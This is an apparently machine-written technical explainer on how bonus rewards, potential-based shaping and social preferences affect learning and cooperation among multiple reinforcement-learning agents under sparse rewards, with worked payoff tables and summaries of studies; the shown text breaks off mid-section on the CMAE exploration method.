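# Reward Priors and Cooperation in Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Learning

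## What makes rare rewards hard for several learners, and what counts as cooperation?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it comes to favour the actions that earned more reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn this way in one environment, so each agent's reward depends partly on what the others do. Researchers use it for teams of robots, units in strategy games and simulated groups that draw on a common resource.

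Sparse reward makes all of this harder. A reward is sparse when it is zero at almost every step and arrives only when the agents finish a task or a large part of it. Designers often respond by adding structure to the reward before training, such as a bonus for partial progress or a rule for splitting the team's reward. Such a reward prior can speed up learning, but it can also change how the agents treat one another, so it helps to know what cooperation means in a given game before asking whether a method produces it.

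### The basic model

A robot stands in a corridor with a door at the far end. At each step it can move, wait or push. It earns 1 when the door opens, which ends the episode (one attempt from start to finish), and 0 at every other step. The robot's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the sum of the episode's rewards, with a reward that arrives after t steps multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, the return is 0.81 if the door opens after 2 steps and about 0.35 if it opens after 10, so under the best policy the robot opens the door as quickly as it can.

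Rare rewards can be hard even for a single learner. *Learning to Play* (2026) gives the example of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where a player can take many actions without receiving any reward.

If we add a second robot and make the door too heavy for one, the problem becomes a Markov game, also known as a stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines a Markov game by a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a discount factor, and two functions of the current state and the joint action (everyone's actions together). One function gives the probabilities of the next state, and the other gives each agent's reward. A Markov game with one player is the ordinary single-agent problem, and one with a single state is a matrix game, which can be written as a payoff table (*A Survey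 of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026).

### What more learners add

Early in training, robots act almost at random. Suppose each robot makes the needed push with probability 0.1 on any attempt, independently of the others, as happens when each adds its own random noise to its actions. A single robot at a light door succeeds about once in 10 attempts. Two robots push together with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or once in 100 attempts, and five do so with probability 0.1⁵ = 0.00001, or once in 100,000. Until the first success, every attempt returns a reward of zero, so the learners can't tell from the reward which actions are better.

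Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *MIR*, describe this as the exponential sparsity of the joint action sequences that lead to reward. In one of their mazes, an agent must unlock a door before its partner can reach the exit, and the environment gives a reward only when both have arrived. *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents* (2021) proves a related bound. If n agents have L actions each, there are Lⁿ joint actions. Agents that choose uniformly at random need more than Lⁿ × ln(Lⁿ) steps on average to try them all. With five actions each, that is about 80 steps for two agents and about 25,000 for five. Hitting one rewarded combination takes fewer steps, on average 25 for two agents and 3,125 for five, but this number also grows exponentially with the number of agents.

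Adding agents can make reward rarer if the task needs all of them, or more frequent if any one of them can earn it. In the multi-rover task, a benchmark in *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026), a coupling factor sets how many rovers must observe a point at the same time, and a higher factor makes the task harder. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (2023) analyses the opposite case, where any one teammate can earn the reward for the whole team. If each teammate is outside a rewarded state with probability ζ, the probability that at least one of an agent's n − 1 teammates is in a rewarded state is 1 − ζⁿ⁻¹. For ζ = 0.9, that is 10% in a team of two, 34% in a team of five and 86% in a team of twenty. More frequent reward helps only up to a point, because a reward that arrives most of the time whatever an agent does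 carries little information about what that agent did.

Another difficulty is that the value of each learner's actions changes as the others learn. In the two-robot example, suppose each push deducts 0.2 from the shared reward to cover wear. When the second robot pushes half the time, a push by the first adds 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 on average. When the second pushes one time in twenty, the same push adds 0.05 − 0.2 = −0.15, even though the door hasn't changed. At the start of training, when both push one time in ten, a push adds −0.1, so both robots learn to push less, and the less one pushes, the less worthwhile it is for the other to push. They can give up on the door, even though opening it together would give them a shared reward of 0.6.

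This is called non-stationarity. As the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, the probabilities an agent faces depend on the other players' policies, which keep changing even if the underlying environment does not. Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of each action's value, loses its usual guarantee of convergence because the proof requires fixed dynamics. Designers often treat the other agents as part of the environment anyway. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) accepts that description when the opponents' policies are frozen, but not when every agent is learning. Du and colleagues report an argument that non-stationarity can also help, because under certain conditions the changes that a growing population brings can push agents out of habits they would otherwise be stuck in.

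Another difficulty is credit assignment, which means working out whose action, at which moment, caused a reward. If a third robot waits in the corridor while the other two push the door open, all three receive 1. Training then reinforces the third robot's waiting along with the others' pushing, because the shared reward is the same for both. Researchers call this the lazy agent problem.

In *A Cooperation Graph Approach for Multiagent Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Qiu and colleagues (2022) use two terms to distinguish the single-agent problem from the multi-agent one. First-order sparsity is the difficulty one agent has in tracing a late reward back through time to the actions that earned it. Second-order sparsity is the difficulty a team has because it must divide the reward among individuals before it can trace each share back through time. Fu and colleagues argue for that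 order but do not measure it, and they offer no scale for comparing tasks.

Their test task does show how hard rare rewards can make learning. Fifteen agents defend six landmarks against five invaders. One agent cannot slow an invader down, two can hold it still, and three can turn it back. The team receives +1 if every landmark survives to the time limit and −1 otherwise. For up to the first 100,000 episodes, the agents received little except the −1. They got past this stage within 200,000 episodes, using a method that groups agents into clusters and supplies ready-made group actions, such as heading for an invader together. These actions are a form of prior knowledge related to reward priors, but about actions rather than rewards.

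### Three kinds of game

In game theory, a best response is a policy that earns an agent the most when the other agents' policies are fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies that are all best responses to one another, so no agent gains by changing its policy alone. This guarantees only stability, and *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) notes that Nash equilibria can be arbitrarily bad. In the tables below, each cell gives robot 1's payoff and then robot 2's.

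In the shared-reward case every agent receives the same number. Suppose the corridor has two heavy doors, and either will do.

| | Robot 2 pushes left | Robot 2 pushes right |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 pushes left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Robot 1 pushes right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither robot can gain by defecting, because lowering the team's payoff lowers its own by the same amount. But they can still fail to coordinate. If each robot picks a door at random, they choose different doors half the time. A central planner that commands both robots avoids this problem by simply picking a cell. But as Garrido-Merchán explains, treating the pair as one agent preserves the best achievable value and drops the question of which best joint action each separate learner will aim for. A team can also settle on a worse joint action. If the payoff of the right-hand door is cut to 0.5, "both push right" is still a Nash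 equilibrium, because a robot that switches alone gets nothing.

"Cooperative" in this setting describes the reward function, not whether the agents coordinate. A team that never opens a door is still playing a fully cooperative game.

The Stag Hunt is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Here the robots receive separate rewards, and each can either help push the heavy door or fetch a small parcel alone.

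| | Robot 2 pushes | Robot 2 fetches |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 pushes | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Robot 1 fetches | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The game has two equilibria, one where both robots push and one where both fetch. A robot that expects its partner to push with probability p gets an average reward of 4p by pushing and 3 by fetching, so pushing is better only when p exceeds 0.75. Cooperation means settling on the equilibrium that gives every robot a higher reward. A robot loses nothing by cooperating if its partner does too, but it risks being alone at the door. Zhang, Zardini and colleagues (2024) note in *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that the equilibria learning algorithms reach are often not unique and can differ widely in efficiency. Noisy independent learners tend towards the safer equilibrium, where both fetch.

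In a social dilemma, cooperating lowers the reward of the agent that does it. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, used here with the payoffs from the test environments in *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025). These payoffs fit the corridor if each robot starts with 1 and every push widens a gap, which gives each robot 4 and takes 6 from the pusher.

| | Robot 2 pushes | Robot 2 waits |
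|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 pushes | 3, 3 | −1, 5 |
| Robot 1 waits | 5, −1 | 1, 1 |

A push changes the pusher's own payoff by 4 − 6 = −2 and the pair's total by 8 − 6 = +2. Each robot therefore gets a higher payoff by waiting, whatever its partner does, but two robots that both wait get 1 each, while two that both push get 3 each. Cooperation here means accepting a lower payoff to raise the pair's total, so a robot that learns well from its own reward alone will learn not to cooperate.

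Guo and colleagues define social dilemmas more broadly. Under their definition, everyone must do better when all cooperate than when all defect, and better than an agent that cooperates while others defect. Agents must also have at least one of two reasons to defect, which are fear, where defecting earns a higher reward when few others cooperate, and greed, where it does so when many cooperate. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both. The Stag Hunt has only fear, which is enough to make it a dilemma under this definition. An agent that fetches gets 3 whatever its partner does, while an agent that pushes gets 0 if its partner fetches and 4 if its partner pushes. The narrower definition, in which each agent gains by defecting, distinguishes the Stag Hunt from the Prisoner's Dilemma. This distinction matters because assurance that the partner will cooperate is enough to solve a Stag Hunt but doesn't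 help in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Payments can change what kind of game a task is. Du and colleagues illustrate this with football. Players who care only about winning will pass to a better-placed teammate. If their club pays them for each goal they score, some will shoot when they should pass. If the opposing manager offers a larger sum to whoever first scores an own goal, the players face a social dilemma. A designer who adds individual bonuses to a team task similarly risks setting each agent's interests against the team's.

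### Free riding, exploitation and bonus collecting

Free riding is sharing in a benefit that others produce without contributing to it. With three robots at the gap and the same numbers, if two push and one waits, the pushers get 1 + 8 − 6 = 3 each and the one that waits gets 9. The waiting robot free-rides, but the pushers still do better than the 1 they would each get if nobody pushed. Exploitation is gaining at the expense of agents that cooperate. It shows most clearly when only one robot pushes, because that robot ends with −1, worse than if it had never tried, while the other two get 5 each.

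A lazy agent under a shared reward looks much like a free rider, but it idles because training has not taught it the value of helping. It has no payoff of its own to protect, and if its help would raise the team's reward, it loses as much by idling as its teammates do.

Extra rewards also create a failure that doesn't require harming another agent, in which agents collect the bonus without doing the task. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, describe agents that hoard resources or favour subtasks because a badly specified bonus rewards them for it, while the team's goal goes unmet. The usual defence is to limit the reward for repeating an action. In Craftax-Coop, a survival game from *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025), agents gain 0.1 for each unit of food or water they take in and lose 0.1 for each unit that drains away, with a cap on how much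 they can hold, so endless gathering brings no extra reward.

### The test environments

Five environments recur in the experiments. Two of them normally give the whole team one reward.

In Overcooked, a team of cooks, usually two, works in a small grid kitchen. They carry ingredients to a pot, wait for the soup to cook, plate it and take it to a counter. They all get the same reward for each delivery. Some layouts separate the cooks, so they have to pass items to each other, and others have corridors so narrow that the cooks block one another.

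In StarCraft micromanagement, each agent controls one unit in a small battle against units controlled by the game's built-in program. An agent sees only what is near its own unit. The ordinary version rewards the team for damage, kills and victory, while the sparse version gives a reward only for the result.

The other three give each agent its own reward. Escape Room is the smallest. Its door opens only while enough agents hold a lever. An agent that leaves through the door gets a reward of 10, and one that goes to the lever loses 1. Whoever pulls the lever cannot leave that round, so no agent gains by volunteering. It would not help if every agent cooperated by holding the lever, since somebody has to use the door.

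In Clean Up, agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat, and apples grow only while a nearby river stays clean enough. Cleaning earns no reward and takes an agent away from the orchard. Guo and colleagues found that in their seven-agent version, apples grow only if at least three agents clean, and that once enough agents are cleaning, an agent earns more by leaving the cleaning to the others.

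In Commons Harvest, by contrast, agents help the group by holding back. Each apple again gives a reward of 1, but a picked apple regrows with a per-step probability that depends on how many apples remain nearby: 0.025 with three or more, 0.005 with two, 0.001 with one, and zero with none. A patch that has been stripped bare therefore never regrows. In the open version, which has no walls between patches, one greedy agent was enough to severely reduce everyone's returns.

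Commons Harvest is hard to classify. Guo and colleagues call it a tragedy of the commons, in which selfish use ruins a shared resource. Yet when they mixed agents trained on a common reward with agents trained on individual rewards, they found fear but no greed, since an agent did better by cooperating if all the others cooperated. For those policies, the game looks more like a Stag Hunt than a Prisoner's Dilemma. The result might well have been different with a defector that took only slightly more than its share.

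### Four forms of reward prior

A reward prior is a designer's assumption, built in before learning starts, about the form, location or division of reward. Reward priors come in four types.

- Bonuses, or shaping rewards, add something to the task reward during training. Chen and colleagues pay an agent for changing what its teammates observe, and *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) pays each agent for finishing its own part, through potential-based shaping, which pays for the discounted change in a number assigned to each state.
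- Assumptions about location direct the search towards the states or joint actions where the designer expects reward to lie.
- Rules of division split a team reward among the agents, or among the moments of an episode.
- Social preferences add a term to an agent's objective that depends on how other agents are doing.

In the example of the gap in the corridor, a social preference can make a robot willing to push. A push reduces the pusher's payoff by a net 2 and raises the other robot's by 4. If each robot adds its partner's payoff, weighted by w, to its own, a push is worth −2 + 4w to the pusher, which is positive when w exceeds one half. At w = 1 the two robots have the same objective and the dilemma disappears, but they now learn from a single shared reward and so face the credit assignment problem.

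## Which extra rewards leave the equilibria of a game unchanged?

Suppose two robots must deliver a package. Delivery pays the team 2.5 and ends the episode, and the robots can deliver at any step. To encourage teamwork, the designer adds a bonus of 1 for each handoff from one robot to the other. After a handoff they need a step to get back into position, so they can collect the bonus every two steps. With γ = 0.9, a bonus that arrives two steps later counts for 0.9² = 0.81 as much, and endless passing is worth

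1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26.

Delivering immediately is worth only 2.5, so the best policy is now to pass the package back and forth forever. A large enough delivery reward would stop this, but the designer would have to work out in advance how much reward each possible loop can yield.

Real systems have fallen into such loops. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated cyclist that earned a bonus for moving towards a goal and learned to ride in small circles. A football robot with a bonus for touching the ball learned to stand beside it and vibrate.

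### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell proposed a remedy for single agents in 1999. Instead of paying for an event, the designer assigns a number Φ to every state, called its potential, and pays the agent for the discounted change in potential. In a game with several agents, agent i gets the following extra reward when the state changes from s to s′:

F_i(s, s′) = γΦ_i(s′) − Φ_i(s)

In the package example, let the state just after a handoff have potential 1 and every other state potential 0. Entering the handoff state gives an extra reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Leaving it gives 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, which is discounted to −0.9 because it comes one step later. The two cancel, so a round trip gives no net extra reward, even if repeated forever.

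The robots can't keep the 0.9 by staying put either. Each step of waiting in the handoff state gives a reward of 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and over an endless wait these losses have a discounted sum of −0.9, which cancels the 0.9. If the robots make one handoff and then deliver, they get 0.9 + 0.9 × (2.5 − 1) = 2.25, the same as for a delivery one step late without shaping.

### Why the extra rewards cancel

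The same cancellation happens for any potential and any sequence of states. Write s₀ for the starting state, s₁ for the next one, and so on. With discounting, the extra rewards at the first three steps are:

- γΦ_i(s₁) − Φ_i(s₀)
- γ²Φ_i(s₂) − γΦ_i(s₁)
- γ³Φ_i(s₃) − γ²Φ_i(s₂)

The first term of each line reappears in the next line with a minus sign. After T steps, everything has cancelled except

γᵀΦ_i(s_T) − Φ_i(s₀).

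If the episode never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero because γᵀ does. If the episode ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero, which makes the first term zero. In both cases, only −Φ_i(s₀) remains.

With the other agents' policies fixed, shaping lowers agent i's return by Φ_i(s₀) whatever policy it chooses, and the starting state doesn't depend on agent i's actions. A policy that earned 0.3 more than another before shaping still earns 0.3 more afterwards. Agent i's best responses therefore stay the same. This holds for every agent, so the Nash equilibria stay the same too. The agents can have different potentials, and some can have none.

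Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, published this argument for Markov games. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved the result by a different route and added a converse. Their theorem covers general-sum games, in which the agents' payoffs need not cancel out, and it has two parts:

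- **Sufficiency.** If every agent's extra reward has the potential-based form, the shaped game and the original game have the same Nash equilibria.
- **Necessity.** If the extra rewards do not have this form, there may exist transition probabilities and task rewards for which an equilibrium of the shaped game is not an equilibrium of the original.

Lu and colleagues prove necessity by constructing such a game. One player can reach a state directly or by a detour. Suppose the bonuses on the detour total 1 more than those on the direct route, which can't happen with potentials once discounting is included. The direct route is given a task reward of half that difference, 0.5, and the detour none. The direct route is then better by 0.5 until the bonuses are added, which makes the detour better by 0.5.

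Necessity means that an extra reward without the potential-based form changes the equilibria of at least one game, but not necessarily of every game. Although a handoff bonus of 0.2 lacks this form, it does no harm in the package example, because one handoff followed by delivery would be worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.45, less than the 2.5 for delivering at once. But the designer has to know the rest of the game to know that 0.2 is safe, while a potential-based reward is safe without that knowledge.

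### Conditions that are easy to break

The shaping reward must use the same γ as the learner. If the handoff state has a potential of 3, and the shaping uses γ = 1 while the robots discount by 0.9, entering the state gives a shaping reward of 3 and waiting there gives 0. The robots then do best to make one handoff and stand still for ever, because 3 is more than 2.5. *SAT-MARL* (Ritz, Phan and colleagues, 2020) trained up to eight agents in a simulated factory, and in most experiments used γ = 1 for the shaping but 0.95 for the learners. The paper acknowledges the mismatch but judges its practical effect negligible in that factory. It also notes that learners using deep neural networks have no proof of optimality anyway.

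If a time limit stops the robots after five steps while the package is in the handoff state, the term γ⁵Φ(s₅) = 0.59 is left over, and the robots can earn it by making sure the package is in that state when time runs out. Forbes and colleagues credit the standard fix to Grzes, who in 2017 proposed setting the potential to zero at the last step of an episode, whatever state the agents are in.

Potentials may also change during training, which matters when a program learns them from data. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the equilibria survive if each potential is the one that applied when the agent arrived in the state:

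F(s, t, s′, t′) = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t and t′ are the arrival times. If a state has potential 1 when an agent enters it and 0.5 when the agent leaves, the shaping reward on leaving must subtract the full 1. If it subtracted only 0.5, the terms would no longer cancel and the agent would keep a net gain in reward. The proof does not require the potential to converge. *MARS-RA* (2026) relies on this result to turn estimates of each agent's contribution, which keep changing during training, into shaping rewards.

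In many tasks the agents see only part of the state. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) argue that potentials assigned to observations preserve the equilibria in the same way, though they only sketch the argument.

### Equilibria stay, but learners may reach a different one

Shaping that leaves every equilibrium in place can still help, partly because it changes the order in which agents try things. Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for a single Q-learner, adding a fixed potential Φ has the same effect as starting the learner's value estimates at Φ(s) and leaving the rewards alone. Devlin and Kudenko extended the proof to several learners. The proof requires that agents choose actions by comparing estimated values, as most Q-learners do. It fails for potentials that change over time, because the starting estimates are set before those changes happen.

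A potential therefore acts as an initial estimate of how good each state is. A single learner that explores enough will eventually correct a wrong estimate. With several learners, the estimate affects how each agent acts early on, which changes what the others experience, and the group may settle on a different joint policy.

Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this in a small game for two agents. Agent 1 first chooses between a safe route, which gives a reward of 9, and a risky one. On the risky route, each agent picks a or b, and they get 10 if they match and −10 if they don't. The safe route and the two ways of matching are the game's three equilibria. As in the Stag Hunt, reaching the better outcome depends on the partner.

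The experimenters ran each version 100 times for 100,000 episodes. Without shaping, the agents matched 72% of the time. With a potential that rose along the path to a match, they matched 100% of the time, and after 2,000 episodes they were already more likely to match than the unshaped agents ever became. A third group had a misleading potential that was highest in the state where the agents fail to match. These agents never settled on failing to match, because that is not an equilibrium. They didn't settle on matching either, but all moved to the safe route in about 10,000 episodes, compared with 29,000 for the agents without shaping.

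A fourth group received ordinary bonuses, including 10 for entering the risky branch and 30 for failing to match. Failing to match was then worth 10 + 30 − 10 = 30, while matching was worth 10 + 10 = 20, so the agents learned not to match. With these bad bonuses, their task reward was 20 points per episode below the best outcome, compared with 1 point below under a bad potential.

The theorem does not guarantee faster learning. The misleading potential sped learning up, but towards the worse equilibrium. In other cases, a bad potential can slow learning down because agents spend time exploring the wrong states. Lu and colleagues recommend choosing Φ_i(s) close to the return that agent i can expect from state s at equilibrium. If the potential equals that return exactly, the agent can judge an action from the reward at the very next step. Knowing those returns would require solving the game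 first, so in practice the potential is an approximation. A game with several equilibria can also have several sets of expected returns, so the choice of potential can favour one equilibrium over another.

Designers can also use potentials to encourage a style of play. *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* used them in KeepAway, a simulated football task, to encourage teammates to spread out or take on particular roles.

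### Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Potential-based shaping cannot help if a game's only equilibrium is bad. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma at the gap in the corridor, a starting potential of 2 lowers all of a robot's payoffs by 2. If both robots push, each gets 1 instead of 3, and a robot that waits while its partner pushes gets 3 instead of 5. Waiting still gives a robot 2 more than pushing, whatever the other robot does.

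Whether a designer wants to preserve the equilibria depends on the game. When all agents share one reward, the best joint policy is an equilibrium, so the designer has good reason to preserve the equilibria. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, any extra reward that makes cooperation stable must change them. A social preference can make cooperation stable if a robot gives enough weight to its partner's payoff, but no potential-based reward can.

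Repeating the game matters because agents can then respond to what their partner did before. In *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008) gave each agent 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one agent defected, it received 4 and the cooperator received 0. The discount factor was 0.9, and each agent could see what both had done in the previous round.

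Babes and colleagues based their potential on a strategy called Pavlov, which cooperates if both agents made the same choice in the last round and defects otherwise. Two Pavlov players who cooperate get 3 in every round, which is worth 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30. If one of them defects, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation, so the state after a lone defection is worth 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28. Defecting is therefore worth 4 + 0.9 × 28 = 29.2, less than the 30 from cooperating. Pavlov against Pavlov is an equilibrium, and they used its state values, 30 and 28, as potentials.

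The equilibrium holds by only a narrow margin. If the payoff for a lone defection rises from 4 to 5, defecting is worth 30.2 and the equilibrium disappears. Babes and colleagues note that agents would then need to remember two rounds.

They tested the shaped learner against an ordinary Q-learner and against a player that always cooperates. Each run lasted 40,000 rounds. The table gives the average payoff per round over the last 5,000 rounds, across 1,000 runs.

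| Strategy | Against a Q-learner: 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Against a constant cooperator: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learner with shaping | 2.25 | 2.79 | 2.81 | 3.97 |
| Q-learner without shaping | 1.51 | 2.78 | 2.92 | 3.97 |
| Tit-for-tat (copies the partner's last move) | 2.93 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 3.00 |
| Always cooperate | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 3.00 |

Shaping hardly changed the median payoff. Two ordinary Q-learners often learned to cooperate without it, because the game already had a cooperative equilibrium. Shaping helped in the poorer runs, raising the 25th-percentile payoff from 1.51 to 2.25. The benefit also depended on the learning rates, and it disappeared when the opponent learned so slowly that the shaped agent adapted to the opponent first.

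In the last column, where the partner always cooperated, the shaped agent learned to defect and earned nearly 4 per round, just as the unshaped one did. Defecting is the best response to such a partner, and potential-based shaping preserves best responses. So the shaping helped the agent learn to cooperate with a partner that would react to defection, but it didn't stop the agent from defecting against one that wouldn't.

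### When the agents' plans conflict

Someone still has to supply the potential. In *Plan-based reward shaping for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2016), Devlin and Kudenko obtained it from an automated planner. The planner lists steps, such as "go to room A" and "take flag A", and the potential rises with each step the agent completes. An agent that strays from its plan keeps the potential of the last step it reached, so it remains free to explore.

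In the test task, two agents collected six flags spread over seven rooms. When both had reached the exit, each received 100 for every flag the pair had collected, and the task gave no other rewards. An agent could see only its own position and the flags it had picked up itself.

Pairs given a joint plan, which divided the six flags between the two agents, consistently learned to collect them all. In other pairs, each agent had an individual plan, made as if it were alone, so both plans included all six flags. Since a flag can be taken only once, at least one agent could not complete its plan.

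Pairs with conflicting plans usually settled on an unequal division of labour. Agent 1 became a lazy agent, ignoring its plan and walking straight to the exit while agent 2 collected every flag. Both still received the full 600, but later than necessary, so the discounted reward was lower than with a joint plan. They still did better than pairs with no shaping.

Devlin and Kudenko tried several ways to get agent 1 to help. A competitive reward function made it collect some flags, but even pairs with a joint plan no longer collected all six. The agents followed their plans for two or three flags and then left, because they could not rely on the next flag still being there.

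Starting all value estimates at 600, the highest possible reward, worked better. It makes untried actions look attractive, so the agents explore more. Pairs with individual plans then typically learned the coordinated behaviour, though less reliably than pairs with a joint plan. Their improvement over the earlier setting fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.064). The method was also so slow that the experimenters could complete only one run with twelve flags.

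Giving the agents plans that overlapped less also helped, but writing such plans requires some of the coordination that individual plans were meant to avoid. With twelve flags and three agents, however, individual plans worked well. The third agent started in the middle of the map, the agents competed for fewer flags, and they usually divided the flags sensibly. The harm from conflicting plans therefore depended on the layout of the task as well as the shaping method.

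### Fading the bonus out

Potentials are awkward when the designer already has a useful bonus that does not fit the form. A simple alternative is to keep the bonus and shrink it to zero during training. Behboudian and colleagues published a method of this kind, called PIES, in 2022. As Forbes and colleagues describe it, PIES multiplies the shaping reward by a coefficient that falls step by step to zero, so the agent finishes training on the task reward alone.

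In the package example, endless passing remains the best policy until the handoff bonus falls to about 0.53. From there down to 0.25, a single needless handoff before delivery is still worthwhile. The best policy matches that of the original task only when the bonus is below 0.25. The robots therefore spend early training learning habits they later have to unlearn, and if the bonus fades too soon, it may disappear before they find the delivery reward. Forbes and colleagues similarly criticize the method for protecting the task by removing the bonus from part of the training.

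### Converting a bonus into a potential

Another approach is to keep the bonus throughout and subtract it later. This is useful for intrinsic rewards, bonuses that a program gives itself, for instance for visiting unfamiliar states.

In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a conversion meant to turn any reward that depends on the current state, the action and the next state into a potential over states and actions. According to Forbes and colleagues, Behboudian and colleagues later proved that the conversion does not preserve optimal behaviour in general. It preserves the optimal first action of an episode, but later actions can be suboptimal for the original task. *MARS-RA* still cites the conversion as a safe way to embed arbitrary rewards.

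The simplest method from Forbes and colleagues gives the agent a bonus at each step until the last step of the episode, then subtracts the total, adjusted for discounting. With γ = 0.9, if the agent receives a bonus of 1 at the start of an episode, three steps before the final step, the method deducts 1 / 0.9³ ≈ 1.37 at the final step, which is equivalent to 1 at the start. The agent follows the bonus in the short term, but the bonus adds nothing to the discounted return over a whole episode. A more general version subtracts each bonus after a fixed delay, such as 1 or 10 steps.

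The proof requires that a bonus never depend on actions the agent takes later. Bonuses for novelty or surprise meet this condition, but empowerment rewards, which measure how much influence an agent will have over future states, generally do not.

Forbes and colleagues tested the method in DoorKey, a small grid world where an agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus was largest on the first visit to a position and shrank with each further visit in the same episode. The table shows the setting where the bonus distorted the task most. "Centred" means the method first subtracts the average bonus seen so far.

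| Treatment of the bonus | Average steps per episode after training | Training steps until convergence |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 634.8 | did not converge |
| Plain bonus | 62.0 | 6.07 million |
| Taken back at the end | 634.7 | did not converge |
| Taken back at the end, centred | 51.2 | 1.26 million |
| Taken back after 10 steps | 37.6 | 1.18 million |
| Taken back after 10 steps, centred | 38.0 | 1.19 million |
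| Taken back after 1 step | 35.7 | 5.86 million |
| Taken back after 1 step, centred | 37.5 | 1.67 million |

With the plain bonus, the agent learned to reach the goal but delayed getting there to collect more bonuses. Most of the converted versions removed much of this delay and learned faster. The version in the third row failed even though the same guarantee covers it. When the whole deduction arrives at once, an agent can learn that the last part of an episode is bad, and in DoorKey that part contains the goal. Centring the bonus reduces this effect.

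In the easiest setting, the conversions mattered much less. The agent without a bonus averaged 35.9 steps per episode, and the agent with a plain bonus averaged 37.3.

The converted bonuses also cancel in games with several agents, because they add up to zero in every episode. They therefore can't change what a policy earns when the other agents' policies are fixed. But DoorKey has only one agent, so we can't tell from it whether several agents would learn well from such rewards.

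### Learning the task and the bonus separately

Yang, Meyer and de Nijs (2025), in *Using Assistance Rewards Without Introducing Bias*, leave the bonus unchanged but keep it separate from the task reward. In their method, MATE, each agent learns several policies at once. One policy is trained to maximize the task reward, and each of the others is trained to maximize its own bonus, called an assistance reward. A controller trained only on the task reward selects which policy acts at each step.

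All the policies learn from shared experience. A policy that pursues a bonus can therefore lead the agent to a rare success, and the policy for the task reward can learn from it. If a bonus is misleading, the controller can stop using the policy that pursues it. Yang and colleagues show that the method keeps the convergence properties of the underlying learning algorithm, provided that algorithm can learn from actions chosen by a different policy. Q-learning can do this, but some common methods need a correction.

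One test of MATE used a StarCraft battle with three marines on the agents' side. The task reward was 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and the assistance reward was for damage dealt to the enemy. The assistance reward did not reward staying alive, and agents that pursued it won only about half of their battles. Adding the two rewards gave about the same result, while the task reward alone was too sparse for the agents to learn a good policy. Switching from the assistance reward to the task reward midway through training, an abrupt form of fading, could make learning unstable.

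MATE and an earlier method called IRAT won close to 100% of the time with both of the learning algorithms that Yang and colleagues tried. IRAT gives each agent two policies and limits how much they can differ. Both methods keep the rewards separate, so the experiment supports that approach more than it supports MATE in particular. A drawback of MATE is that each agent has to train a policy for every bonus, as well as one for the task and a controller.

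*ARMS* (2026), a method for automatic reward shaping with several agents, formally treats equivalent reward functions and unchanged Nash equilibria. Yang and colleagues designed MATE for teams with a common goal, so it has no comparable result for games in which the agents' interests differ. In a social dilemma, a controller trained on its own agent's task reward would presumably still learn to choose whichever policy defects.

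## How can knowledge of where reward lies be built into learning?

Fading a bonus out or learning it separately limits the harm it can do, but the designer still has to decide what the bonus should reward. One option is to assume that reward lies in certain places and have the agents search there first.

For example, two agents might have to move a heavy box on a 10 by 10 grid, where the team gets a reward only when the box touches a wall. If the agents and the box can share cells, there are 100³ = 1,000,000 joint states, because each of the three can be in any of 100 cells. But the reward depends only on the position of the box, which has 100 possible values. Agents that try to move the box to new places should therefore find the reward much sooner than agents that try to visit every joint state. Each additional agent multiplies the number of joint states by 100 without adding any box positions.

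*Cooperative Exploration for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced CMAE, a method that assumes reward depends on a small part of the state. *Subspace-Aware Exploration for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Tasks* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used the same assumption in a method called SAME. Xu, Zhang and colleagues point out that reward in football depends on the ball's position, and reward in a battle depends on the enemies' health. Neither method requires the designer to specify which part of the state matters.

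### CMAE: shared goals

CMAE splits the state into components, such as the box's column or an agent's row, and counts how often each value occurs. It measures how evenly the agents have covered a component by its entropy. If the component has value v in a share p(v) of the visited states, its entropy is

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

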